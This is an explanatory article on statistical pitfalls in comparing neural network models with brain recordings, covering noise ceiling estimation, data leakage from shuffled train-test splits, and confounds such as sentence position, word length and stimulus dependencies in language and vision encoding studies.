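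### The missing square root

Researchers can't observe the signal directly, so they estimate the ceiling from how well repeated measurements agree. The best-known method divides the trials into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two averages across stimuli. In the example, each average covers two trials and has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4/2 = 2. The two averages therefore correlate at 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

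This is too pessimistic for the full dataset, because an average of four trials is less noisy than an average of two. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown dealt with the same problem in 1910, when they wanted to know how much more reliable a mental test would become if it were longer. For $k$ times as many trials, their formula turns a reliability $\rho$ into

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

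Doubling the number of trials raises the reliability, the share of variance that is signal, from 1/3 to (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5 for the full average. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of this reliability, which again gives 0.71.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two recordings because noise lowers that correlation twice, once for each recording. A model's predictions contain no recording noise, so noise lowers their correlation with the data only once.

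Many researchers leave out this step. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) points out that split-half reliability looks like a correlation but is the share of variance a perfect model would explain. Treating 0.5 as the maximum correlation gives the example model a score of 0.60/0.5 = 1.2, which is impossible.

Dividing a raw correlation by the reliability, instead of by the square root of the reliability, inflates the score. The mistake is obvious when the score exceeds 1, but easy to miss otherwise. With a reliability of 0.5, a model with a raw correlation of 0.45 would score 0.9, although it has reached only 0.64 of the true ceiling and explains about 40% of the explainable variance. The inflation is worst in noisy data. With a reliability of 0.1, the score would be more than three times too high.

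The mistaken reading appeared to be the most common in van Bree and colleagues' review of the literature. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, for example, treats the corrected split-half correlation as the upper limit on any model's correlation, then squares the ratio of the model's correlation to that limit. By that calculation, the example model would explain 144% of the explainable variance.

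The square root applies only when the score is a correlation. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of brain responses recorded while people formed mental images prompted by what they heard, gives its ceilings as percentages of variance. For the average of two repeats, its formula is 100 times the signal variance, divided by the signal variance plus half the noise variance. With the example's variances, this ceiling is 33%, and the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of 0.33, or 0.58. Dividing a correlation by 0.33, or an $R^2$ by 0.58, would give a meaningless score.

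The same arithmetic applies to human judgments. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) predicts people's ratings of how authentic images look. It splits the raters' scores into two groups, applies the Spearman–Brown correction to the correlation between them, and takes the square root.

### Five ways to estimate the ceiling

The derivation above depends on every trial containing the same signal. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out how five common estimators behave when this is true and when it isn't. They tested their formulas on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and compared the patterns with those in three real datasets. Two contain one person's responses to repeated images. The third contains fMRI recordings of 16 people watching the same 48-minute episode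 of *Sherlock*.

Split-half reliability, with the correction and the square root, estimates the ceiling for responses averaged over trials. Across-trial variance also estimates this ceiling, without splitting the trials. In the example, repeated responses to each stimulus have a variance of 4, which is the noise variance of a single trial. Averaging over four trials reduces it to 1. Subtracting that from the averaged response's total variance of 2 leaves a signal variance of 1, so the ceiling is again $\sqrt{1/2}$.

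Both methods need noise that is independent from trial to trial. If it carries over from one trial to the next, for instance as a slow drift during a scan, they count it as signal and overestimate the ceiling. The split-half method also needs an even number of trials and similar noise levels across them. For very noisy voxels and few stimuli, both methods tend to overestimate the ceiling, because researchers set negative estimates of signal variance to zero but keep the estimates that are too high by chance.

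If the signal itself differs between trials, both methods count the differences as noise and underestimate the ceiling. Suppose the four trials come from four people, and the voxel follows signal A in two of them and an unrelated signal B in the other two. The true ceiling for their averaged response is 0.58, but the estimate from across-trial variance is 0.47. The gap shrinks in proportion to the number of trials, and with 100 such people both figures round to 0.96.

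Averaging across people makes little sense where brains differ a lot, as in the areas that process language. Researchers then fit each person separately and need the ceiling for a single trial, which is 0.45 in the example. Leave-one-out correlation estimates it by correlating one trial with the average of all the others. Trial-to-mean correlation includes the trial in the average it is compared with, so that some of its noise appears on both sides. Maier and colleagues' formulas give these values for signal variance 1 and noise variance 4:

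| Trials | Leave-one-out correlation | Trial-to-mean correlation | True single-trial ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 repeats in one person | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 100 repeats in one person | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 100 people, half following A and half B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

For repeats in one person, one estimate approaches the ceiling from below and the other from above. The trial-to-mean correlation can fall below the ceiling, however, if the trial has less than half the average noise variance. For the mixed group, both estimates end up too low, and adding more people won't fix this. The group average blends A and B, so even without noise it correlates with either signal at only 0.71. Both estimates therefore settle at 0.71 times the true ceiling, or 0.32.

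Leave-one-out prediction is meant to avoid this problem by fitting a regression. The regression predicts one person's voxel from all the other people's recorded voxels, so it can weight the voxels that follow A and ignore the rest. Researchers repeat this with larger and larger groups, fit a curve of the form $c(1 - e^{-n/\tau})$ and take $c$ as the ceiling for infinitely many people. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues introduced the extrapolation in their 2021 comparison of language models, and Schrimpf is also a senior author on the new analysis.

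With enough data the regression could find the true ceiling even in a mixed group, but in practice it has far too many predictors. In the *Sherlock* data, 15 other people with 296 V1 voxels each supply 4,440 predictors for 1,976 time points. Every extra person adds predictors, which increases the regression's errors on new data, but the curve assumes that adding people can only help and that the benefit soon levels off. In Maier and colleagues' simulations the estimate levelled off well below the true ceiling, which they suggest may explain why models so often score above ceilings estimated this way. Because a ceiling that is too low makes every model look better, this also casts doubt on figures such as the nearly 100% that the best language models reached in 2021.

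For averaged responses, Maier and colleagues recommend estimating the noise ceiling from across-trial variance, and treating the estimate as a lower bound if the signal may differ between trials. For single trials from one person, they recommend leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound. For single trials from different people, only lower bounds are available. They suggest using whichever of leave-one-out correlation, leave-one-out prediction and simpler versions of that prediction gives the highest estimate for each voxel, and making that choice on separate data.

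Maier and colleagues want researchers who have only a lower bound on the ceiling to report the model's score as an interval. The bottom of the interval is the raw score, since the true ceiling could be as high as 1. The top is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For example, a raw correlation of 0.24 with an estimated ceiling of 0.30 would be reported as "between 0.24 and 0.80". A paper that reported only 0.80 would give just the most favourable end of that range.

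Estimates also vary by chance. In simulations by Lage-Castellanos and colleagues, split-half estimates varied more from one dataset to the next than estimates based on differences between scanning runs, though both were right on average. A model can therefore exceed an estimated ceiling even when the formula is correct. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* takes the square root correctly, but its model still exceeded the ceiling in 176 of 1,012 combinations of person and task. The five people with the least reliable data accounted for 42% of these cases, and their ceilings were probably underestimated.

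### Repeats in one person and recordings from other people

A noise ceiling computed from one person's repeats is the limit on predicting that person's responses. It includes everything that recurs in those responses, even quirks that no one else has. A ceiling computed from other people's brains is based on how well their responses predict this person's, so it mostly excludes the quirks. For example, if one participant's voxel responds unusually strongly to dogs every time, the extra response would count as signal in the ceiling from her own repeats but not in the one from other people's recordings.

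The choice between them depends on the claim. Researchers need repeats from the same person to test whether a model captures everything predictable in that person's data, but they need data from other people to test whether it captures what human brains have in common. Maier and colleagues note that only signals shared by most people should count when judging whether a model is brain-like, which would lower the true ceiling. This lower ceiling is the relevant one for shared human concepts, but Maier and colleagues' estimators don't measure it directly.

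Researchers often have no choice. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) studied people listening to stories, and argue that hearing a story a second time involves different mental processes from the first. They correlated each listener with the average of all listeners, including that listener. They say this biases the ceiling upward and makes their models' scores conservative. That would hold if listeners' brains responded alike, but in the mixed group in the table, the same method gave 0.33 when the true value was 0.45. Kumar and colleagues also warn about using the method when people's brains differ considerably.

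In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) also used story data. They fitted a regression to predict each listener's responses from the average of the other listeners' responses. The weights can adjust to the individual, but the regression can only use signals that survive the averaging.

A noise ceiling calculated from other people's responses can be higher than one calculated from the same person's repeated responses. In *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2022) calculated both for the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For the within-person ceiling, they correlated the average of two responses to an image with the third response. For the between-person ceiling, they correlated each person's responses with the average of the other seven people's. The between-person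 ceiling was higher because averaging seven people removes more noise than averaging two repeats. Models trained on a person's full data scored significantly above the within-person ceiling, which isn't a true limit for a model because both sides of the correlation contain noise.

*A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* uses activity in the neocortex to predict activity in the cerebellum, so both the predictor and the target are noisy. It gives the highest correlation to expect as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the worked example, a single trial has a reliability of 0.2, so one trial predicts another from the same brain at $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.2}$ = 0.20. A perfect model has a reliability of 1, so it reaches $\sqrt{0.2 \times 1}$ = 0.45.

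So a model can predict a person's brain response better than a second recording of the same brain does. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* uses predicted responses in place of recorded ones because they contain less noise. Because of this difference in noise, a model that predicts a person's responses better than other people's recordings do need not be more similar to that person than other people are. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to treat a brain as another candidate model, as the NeuroAI Turing Test proposes.

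### What reaching the ceiling leaves open

When the ceiling is low, a model can reach it with a low score. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues compare a voxel with a score of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.2 to one with a score of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.8. Both scores are half the ceiling, but the model accounts for 1% of the measured variance in the first voxel and 16% in the second, and the evidence that it predicts anything in the first is much weaker. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the raw score and the ceiling separately. In a real example, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues' 2024 study of sentence reading, the between-subject ceiling was only 0.32.

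Low ceilings also make the ratio very uncertain. If a ceiling of 0.2 could be off by 0.05 either way, a raw score of 0.15 might be from 60% to 100% of the true ceiling. The same error on a ceiling of 0.8 would put a raw score of 0.6 between 71% and 80%. Pospisil and Bair (2021) found that some methods of correcting for noise substantially overestimate how well models fit, argued that even the best methods are of limited use without confidence intervals, and developed an estimator that provides them.

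Better data can raise the noise ceiling, so a network that once reached it can fall short. *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, which compares image networks with human fMRI using RSA, counts a network as fully capturing a brain area if its correlation exceeds the lower bound of the ceiling. The paper found much higher ceilings than Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte did in 2014, so the same network could pass this test on the older data and fail it on the newer data.

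Conversely, the right model may never reach the ceiling, because the formula accounts only for noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated voxel responses as weighted sums of 128 features, then fitted those same features to 126 training stimuli with ridge regression. Even with the best penalty, the predictions fell short of the ceiling, so a gap of this kind is not evidence against the features.

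A noise ceiling is also specific to the stimuli used to estimate it. *AVID* found that, in some brain regions, responses were more reliable for stimuli that produced more vivid mental images. Choosing such stimuli would therefore raise the ceiling in those regions. The stimuli also determine what a model has to predict, so if every animal in the test set is a mammal on grass, a perfect score doesn't show that the model can predict responses to other animals or settings.

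Some of what repeats across trials does not come from neurons representing the stimulus. A frightening scene in a film may speed up everyone's heart and draw everyone's eyes to the same spot. Maier and colleagues count such effects as signal because they recur and a model of the film could in principle predict them. A model might then score higher for predicting changes in heart rate.

Distinctions that fMRI is too coarse to record don't lower the noise ceiling, because they aren't part of the measured variance. A model that lacks those distinctions could still score 100% of the ceiling.

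Even when the recording contains a distinction, that distinction may account for only a tiny part of the variance. Suppose a voxel's signal is 1 for every animal and −1 for every object. The test set has 500 animals and 500 objects, and ten of the objects are toy animals. A model that predicts 1 for anything that looks like an animal and −1 for everything else gets only the ten toys wrong. Its predictions correlate with the signal at 0.98, so it explains 96% of the explainable variance.

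Only the ten toy images test whether the model distinguishes being an animal from looking like one, and it fails on all ten. An error of a few percent in the noise ceiling would be enough to hide this failure. Without the toys, the model would have explained 100% of the explainable variance.

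## What else can produce a high score

In the toy animal example, looking like an animal is a confound. It varies with the property of interest, so a model that represents only appearance can get the same score as one that represents the property. Some confounds are in the stimuli, as this one is. Others come from the order in which people saw the stimuli or from how researchers split the data, and these can give a high score to a model that has no information about the stimuli.

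### Neighbours in the training set

Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other whatever the person is reading, and successive sentences in a passage tend to share a topic. In a shuffled split, researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, so most test sentences have a close neighbour in the training set. A contiguous split avoids this by holding out whole passages or stories.

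Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues used shuffled splits in their 2021 comparison of language models. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed the same three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) to see how much the shuffling mattered.

| Dataset | People | What they did | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 10 | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI, 627 sentences |
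| Fedorenko2016 | 5 | Read 52 eight-word sentences, word by word | 97 electrodes, 416 words |
| Blank2014 | 5 | Listened to 8 stories | fMRI, 60 regions, 1,317 time points |

They built a baseline called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model, or OASM, which contains no words. Every stimulus gets its own unit, active only for that stimulus. A blur then makes each unit partly active for neighbouring stimuli in the same passage, sentence or story. With two passages of two sentences each, the features might look like this:

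| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose a voxel's response to A1 is 2 above its average, and A2 is in the test set. Without a constant term, the smallest weights that reproduce the response to A1 are 2.41 on unit 1 and 1.03 on unit 2. These weights predict 1.45 above average for A2, which is a good guess if the signal changed little between the two sentences. If all of passage A is in the test set, no training sentence activates units 1 and 2, so their weights stay at zero and the model predicts the average. OASM scores zero on a contiguous split by construction.

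On shuffled splits, OASM roughly matched or outperformed GPT2-xl, the best model of 2021, at predicting brain activity. This held in all three datasets, with and without a ridge penalty, and for three ways of extracting GPT2-xl's activations.

Two models with equal scores could still be predicting different parts of the response. Variance partitioning tests for this by fitting each set of features alone and then both together. For feature sets $A$ and $B$, the variance that only $A$ explains and the variance they share are

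$$U_A = R^2_{A+B} - R^2_B, \qquad C = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A+B}.$$

If a language model alone has an $R^2$ of 0.10, a simple baseline 0.09 and the two together 0.11, the language model uniquely explains 0.02 and shares 0.08 with the baseline. The baseline then accounts for 80% of what the language model explains.

By this measure, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-xl explained in the passages, over half in the single sentences and nearly all in the stories. Some of that variance may still come from language. As Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge, sentences in the same passage are similar in content as well as close in time, and these datasets can't separate the two. But a score isn't evidence about how the brain processes words if a model with no information about the words can match it.

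Shuffling also changed which layers looked most brain-like. In the passage data, GPT2-xl's early and late layers scored highest on shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest on contiguous ones. Across all 48 layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the team extracted the activations. Leakage therefore doesn't raise every layer's score equally, so researchers can't correct for it by relying only on how the layers rank.

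### Which of the 2021 results held up

On contiguous splits, GPT2-xl's scores fell but stayed significantly above OASM's score of zero. The conclusions Schrimpf and colleagues drew from comparing models held up less well.

The 2021 team had reported that transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT2, predict brain responses better than models that take in the whole text at once. Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage on any dataset. Part of the original advantage came from which token's activations the 2021 team used. A language model produces a set of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), but the passage data contain one response per sentence. The team used the activations at the last token, which was always a full stop. With this method, left-to-right transformers were significantly better in 51% of pairwise comparisons on the passage data with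 contiguous splits. Averaging or summing the activations over all the tokens in the sentence reduced that to below 10%.

The 2021 paper also reported that models which did well on one dataset did well on the others. On contiguous splits, both this correlation and the one between next-word prediction and brain scores depended on two static word embeddings, which are not really language models. They give each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers beside "river" as beside "loan". Both scored low on everything, and two points that are low on both axes of a graph can produce a correlation that the other points lack. Without them, the correlation with next-word prediction, the team's main evidence that the brain works by prediction, was not significant in any of the three datasets when each model used its best extraction method.

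The gap between static embeddings and models that use context replicated in all three datasets, but it has more than one possible explanation.

### Position and length

Schrimpf and colleagues also found that untrained language models, with random weights, predict brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a model's computations more like the brain's.

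*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a simpler explanation for the passage data. An untrained GPT2-xl still adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each token according to its position, so sentences in the same place in a passage get similar activations. Its first layer also tends to push activations above zero, so when researchers sum them over a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals. A regression can therefore recover sentence position and length from the untrained network's activations. These two properties predicted the voxels better than any combination that included the untrained network.

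Hadidi and colleagues extended the test to all three datasets, using a baseline of position and word rate. For the passages, the baseline was each sentence's place in the passage and its number of words. For the stories, it was the number of words in each two-second scan, plus signals that ramp up at the start of the story and then level off. For the single sentences, it was word position alone. In each dataset, this baseline accounted for over 98% of the variance that untrained GPT2-xl explained. Adding the untrained network to the baseline did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or region.

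Trained models explained little more than the baseline did. For the passages, the baseline plus GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, accounted for over 85% of what trained GPT2-xl explained. Without GloVe, the baseline accounted for over 80% for the single sentences and nearly 100% for the stories. Adding GPT2-xl to the baseline gave a significant improvement in about 3.4% of voxels for the passages, 4.7% of electrodes for the single sentences and none of the regions for the stories. Three other language models with quite different designs gave similar results.

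These figures show that most of GPT2-xl's score cannot be credited to anything beyond position and length, but not that the model predicts only those two things. In the numerical example above, the language model's richer features might account for anything between 0.02 and 0.10 of the variance, because the regression cannot determine how to divide the shared 0.08. It is also unclear whether position should be treated as a confound. In many of the electrodes, activity rises from word to word through a sentence, and the researchers who first reported this took it as a sign of the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they were right, subtracting position removes some of the process that researchers want to study. At the start of a story, though, the rise may be of no linguistic interest.

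Overfitting could also hide a real contribution from GPT2-xl, because large models overfit small, noisy datasets more than a few simple features do. To reduce overfitting, the team used banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty, but they still list it as a limitation.

### Nastase's reply

The 2025 preprint of this work had a stronger title, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, and attributed the interesting connections in the three datasets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with brain recordings of people listening to stories, responded at length in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). He calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about the methodological errors, but he worries that readers will use it to dismiss encoding models altogether, as he thinks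 happened after earlier corrections in fMRI research.

His first objection is about how common the error is. He checked papers from several of the most active groups and found that they had used contiguous splits, separate scanner runs or entirely held-out stories. He admits that the selection reflects the work he knows best, including his own. In the later journal version, Hadidi and colleagues gave a fuller count. Among 28 language studies that used other datasets, they found one with shuffled splits. They found eight studies with shuffled splits in all, only one of which clearly reported using them.

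Nastase also argues that a result can fail to appear in these datasets and still be true. Two of the datasets have five participants each and the third has ten. Two of the three use isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a language model little context. Caucheteux and King found the correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG. Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who had each heard five hours of stories, though they used it to make a different point.

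He also worries about the choice of voxels. Following the 2021 study, the reanalysis kept only voxels that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Such a voxel might respond equally to every sentence, whereas an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. He suggests that this selection might favour voxels that simple baselines predict unusually well, and points out that other groups find strong language-model predictions well outside these areas. He also raises questions about preprocessing, because OASM would have benefited if slow drifts had been left in the scanner signal.

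Other comments concern the statistics. The preprint set negative $R^2$ values to zero voxel by voxel, which can hide a poor regression fit, and standardised the features on the whole dataset, which leaks a little information from the test set. The journal version sets only negative participant averages to zero and standardises using only the training data. It also states that preprocessing removed slow drifts, and it lists the choice of voxels as a limitation.

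The two sides now disagree about little. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. One study it cites found that better next-word prediction went with higher brain scores within families of models but not across them. In another, brain scores stopped tracking next-word prediction later in training. The larger datasets give good reason to think that better language models often predict brain activity better. They don't justify the 2021 inference that the brain itself is predicting words, because a model that improves at next-word prediction also learns much else about language.

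### Word meaning against word order

Even with leakage, researchers can test which parts of a sentence contribute to the score. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT2-xl and the passage data in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They fitted the regression on the original sentences, then gave the network altered versions of the test sentences and measured how well its activations predicted people's responses to the originals.

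| What GPT2-xl received | Correlation with the brain response |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| The same words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Function words only ("in", "every", "to", "that") | 0.06 |
| Random words | 0.03 |
| Random sentence | 0.01 |

Reversing the words lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the nouns, verbs and other content words eliminated most of it. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match depends mainly on word meaning and much less on syntax. They caution that an fMRI response to a whole sentence may be too slow to show effects of structure, and that GPT2-xl may partly reconstruct the original from scrambled words. They also note that their materials contained few sentences like "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl",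 where the reader can tell who did what only from the word order.

The row for another sentence from the same passage looks different in the light of OASM. A different sentence did as well as a paraphrase, while one from another passage on the same topic did far worse. The authors attribute this to closeness in meaning. But they had split the sentences at random, and a regression that depended mostly on which passage a sentence came from would produce the same pattern. (With five test groups, about half the "replaced" sentences had also stayed in their original places, though a check with two groups gave the same overall pattern.)

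Another of their results points more directly to leakage. When they both trained and tested the regression on random word lists, and gave GPT2-xl the preceding lists of the passage as context, the score was unexpectedly high, given that random lists have no sentence meaning for the model and the brain to share. Neighbouring lists did share context, so their activations resembled each other, as neighbouring brain responses do. The authors suspected an unwanted interaction between the context and the way they had split the data.

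Hadidi and colleagues found that, on contiguous splits, position and word rate accounted for around 55% of what GloVe's word meanings explained in the passage data, and over 80% of what a set of syntactic features explained. Word meaning still does better than syntax, but both overlap so much with simpler properties that these data are poorly suited to measuring either.

### Backgrounds and word lengths

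The problem also arises in vision. The Brain-Score benchmark for vision networks uses pictures of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. It is meant to measure object recognition, so the background shouldn't matter. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested this with one of Brain-Score's main datasets, a set of recordings from IT cortex for 3,200 images.

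The researchers held out 168 pairs of images that showed the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, and fitted the usual regression to the other images. At test, the network received either the image the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the other image in the pair (the swap condition). Swapping the backgrounds cut the explained variance by more than half for the four networks they tested.

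The backgrounds were random, so they carried no information about which object was present. For background features to improve predictions on new images, the IT neurons themselves must have responded to the backgrounds. Even a perfect copy of IT cortex would then do worse in the swap condition. The experiment shows that the benchmark's users were wrong to treat the score as a measure of object recognition, but it doesn't show that the networks and the monkeys process backgrounds differently.

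The score that remains after the swap is also ambiguous. Malhotra and Bowers point out that the two images still share the object's texture as well as its shape. People mainly use shape to recognise objects, while many networks rely on texture. Shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, so a network's texture features could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the parts of auditory cortex that process speech sounds. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, traces this to a confound, word length. Words with more letters usually have more phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The auditory cortex responds to the sounds and the model's activations carry information about the letters, so a regression can predict the cortical activity from the activations. When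 her group disrupted the information about word length inside a language model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

This is better evidence than a correlation between word length and the score would be, because the researchers changed one property and the prediction disappeared. They knew what to look for because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Toneva warns that similar correlations will be much harder to spot in brain areas whose function is unknown, and those are the areas where a claim about shared concepts would be most interesting.

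### Brain signals before a word

A subtler confound affects what looked like direct evidence that the brain predicts words. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity from electrodes in people listening to a story. They used each word's embedding to predict this activity, and their predictions beat chance up to two seconds before the word began. The predictions were better for words that were easier to guess. The team took this as the missing evidence that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

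Words in a sentence also depend on one another, however. If "Holmes" usually follows "Sherlock", the embedding of "Holmes" contains information about the word before it, and so about the brain's response to that word. Suppose a feature of the next word correlates at 0.3 with the same feature of the current word, which correlates at 0.2 with the current brain response. If the brain responds only to the current word, the next word's feature will still correlate with that response at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the next word is more predictable, so that the two words' features correlate at 0.5, this rises to 0.10. Both findings, the correlation with the next word and its increase with predictability, then appear even though the brain isn't predicting anything.

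Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, using what they call passive control systems, which reflect the words but cannot predict any. They first reproduced both findings in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech and ran the same regression. The embedding of an upcoming word predicted the sound that came before it, and did so better when the word was predictable. The same happened when they replaced the brain data with static word embeddings. Both findings can therefore appear in systems that don't anticipate anything, so neither is proof of anticipation.

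A second MEG dataset, with 27 people, supports this explanation. It used computer-generated speech designed to reduce acoustic links between words. The advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound, and the researchers couldn't find it reliably in the brain data either. That dataset also had less than a tenth as much data per person, which might explain why they couldn't find the advantage reliably in the brain data, but not why it was missing from the sound.

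Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In one analysis they removed repeated word pairs, and in another they subtracted from each embedding what it shared with its neighbours. Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections, and the soundtrack still appeared to predict upcoming words, even in the original 2022 experiment. Subtraction removes what the "Holmes" embedding shares with the "Sherlock" embedding, but the remainder still identifies the word "Holmes", so a regression can relearn from it what sound or brain response usually precedes that word.

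*Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on the study, calls this route from later words to earlier brain activity the "mirage" pathway. It concludes that encoding results are correlational and need experiments that test causes. In the peer reviews published by eLife, a reviewer raised the remaining question of whether the dependencies, which can produce the effect, produce all of it. The authors replied that they were testing a method and don't doubt the large body of other evidence for prediction in the brain.

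Under one proposed rule, activity before a word counts as evidence of prediction only if the embeddings predict it better than they predict a passive system such as the soundtrack. This rule may be too strict. An MEG signal contains a lot of recording noise and a soundtrack contains none, so a brain that does predict words could fail the test. Researchers would need to correct both scores for noise before comparing them.

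### Controls, and what is left after them

The most common remedy is to include nuisance regressors, which are features for properties researchers want to rule out. Nastase notes that many fMRI studies have done this since 2016, usually with word rate, phoneme rate and the phonemes themselves. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues added a marker for silence in their study of story listening. With these features in the regression, variance partitioning attributes to the language model only the variance it explains beyond them.

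This control depends on which nuisances researchers include and how well they measure them. Suppose a voxel's response follows the number of syllables, but the researchers include only the number of words. A language model's activations may carry some information about syllables, and the partition will then credit the model with unique variance that has nothing to do with meaning. The partition can also give the model too little credit when a nuisance varies with meaning, as position in a sentence may vary with the build-up of meaning. According to the soundtrack study, partitioning would be as ambiguous as subtraction for signals before a word, because the dependencies remain in the brain data whatever researchers do to the features.

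Testing on held-out stories solves the problem of neighbours, but it doesn't remove confounds that are present in every story. Long words have more phonemes in the test story too, and if the signal ramps up at the start of one story, it probably does in the next. Nastase lists harder tests, such as predicting responses to words that never occurred in the training data, or to the same story in another person's brain. These rule out a regression that has only memorised particular words or one person's quirks. To separate properties that always occur together, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed, as the background swap did, or build stimuli in which one occurs without the other.

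Some of the match remains on contiguous splits, where GPT2-xl predicts responses to new passages. Under two of the three ways of extracting activations, it predicts them significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined, though the gain is small. Toneva reports that language models her group trained further on brain recordings can predict new people's responses to new stories, using features of speech beyond word length.

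Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, examines whether any sufficiently complex network might correlate with fMRI responses to language. The correlations remained both after Parra reduced the number of dimensions in the activations and under new measures of similarity. They were specific to models trained on human language, which suggests that size or architecture alone does not produce them. But training on human language teaches a model many things besides meaning, including word frequency and typical sentence length.

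The correlations also depended on the models having positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the text. A model needs it to make full use of word order, so removing it could damage the representation of meaning. But positional encoding also lets an untrained GPT2-xl predict brain responses from a sentence's place in a passage. Comparing Parra's models with a baseline of position and word rate on the same recordings would help distinguish these explanations.

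## Why very different models score alike

Even without confounds, a high score is weak evidence that a model is brain-like if models quite unlike the brain can also reach it. The earlier Bayesian calculation depended most on how often they do. Researchers have scored hundreds of networks on the same kinds of brain recording, and good networks with very different designs usually get similar scores.

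### Ties on real recordings

Han and colleagues scored 15 image networks on macaque recordings from Brain-Score. The monkeys viewed 135 textures while V1 and V2 (the next area after V1) were recorded, and 3,200 pictures of objects while V4 and IT were recorded. Eleven of the networks were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other four were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Despite these differences, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT.

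V1 was the exception, because the top three networks there clearly outscored the rest. All three were VOneNets, which have known properties of V1 built into them. So a brain-like design can raise the score, but in the other three areas the networks' scores barely differed. AlexNet, the oldest network in the set, predicted the monkeys' neurons about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet that started from different random weights.

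In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) examined how such ties arise by comparing nine convolutional networks with fMRI data from 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million adjustable weights. All nine had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The weakest left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 20.9% of new images, and the strongest for 4.9%.

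The team used RSA, but with adjustable weights. For each layer, they found the 100 directions along which its activations varied most over 3,020 other photographs. Each direction gave its own table of dissimilarities between the 62 images. They then looked for weights, none below zero, that made the 100 tables add up to the best match for the table from human IT, and combined a network's layers in the same way. They tested the result on people and images left out of the fitting. On average, the nine networks explained these shares of the explainable variance:

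| Networks | Layers left as they were | Directions within layers reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | about 20% | 48% |

All four figures include the weighting of whole layers.

Before the reweighting within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than the ordinary variation in how well people's data predict one another. After the reweighting, all 36 pairs were statistically equivalent by that standard. Neither a network's depth nor its ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to how well it matched IT.

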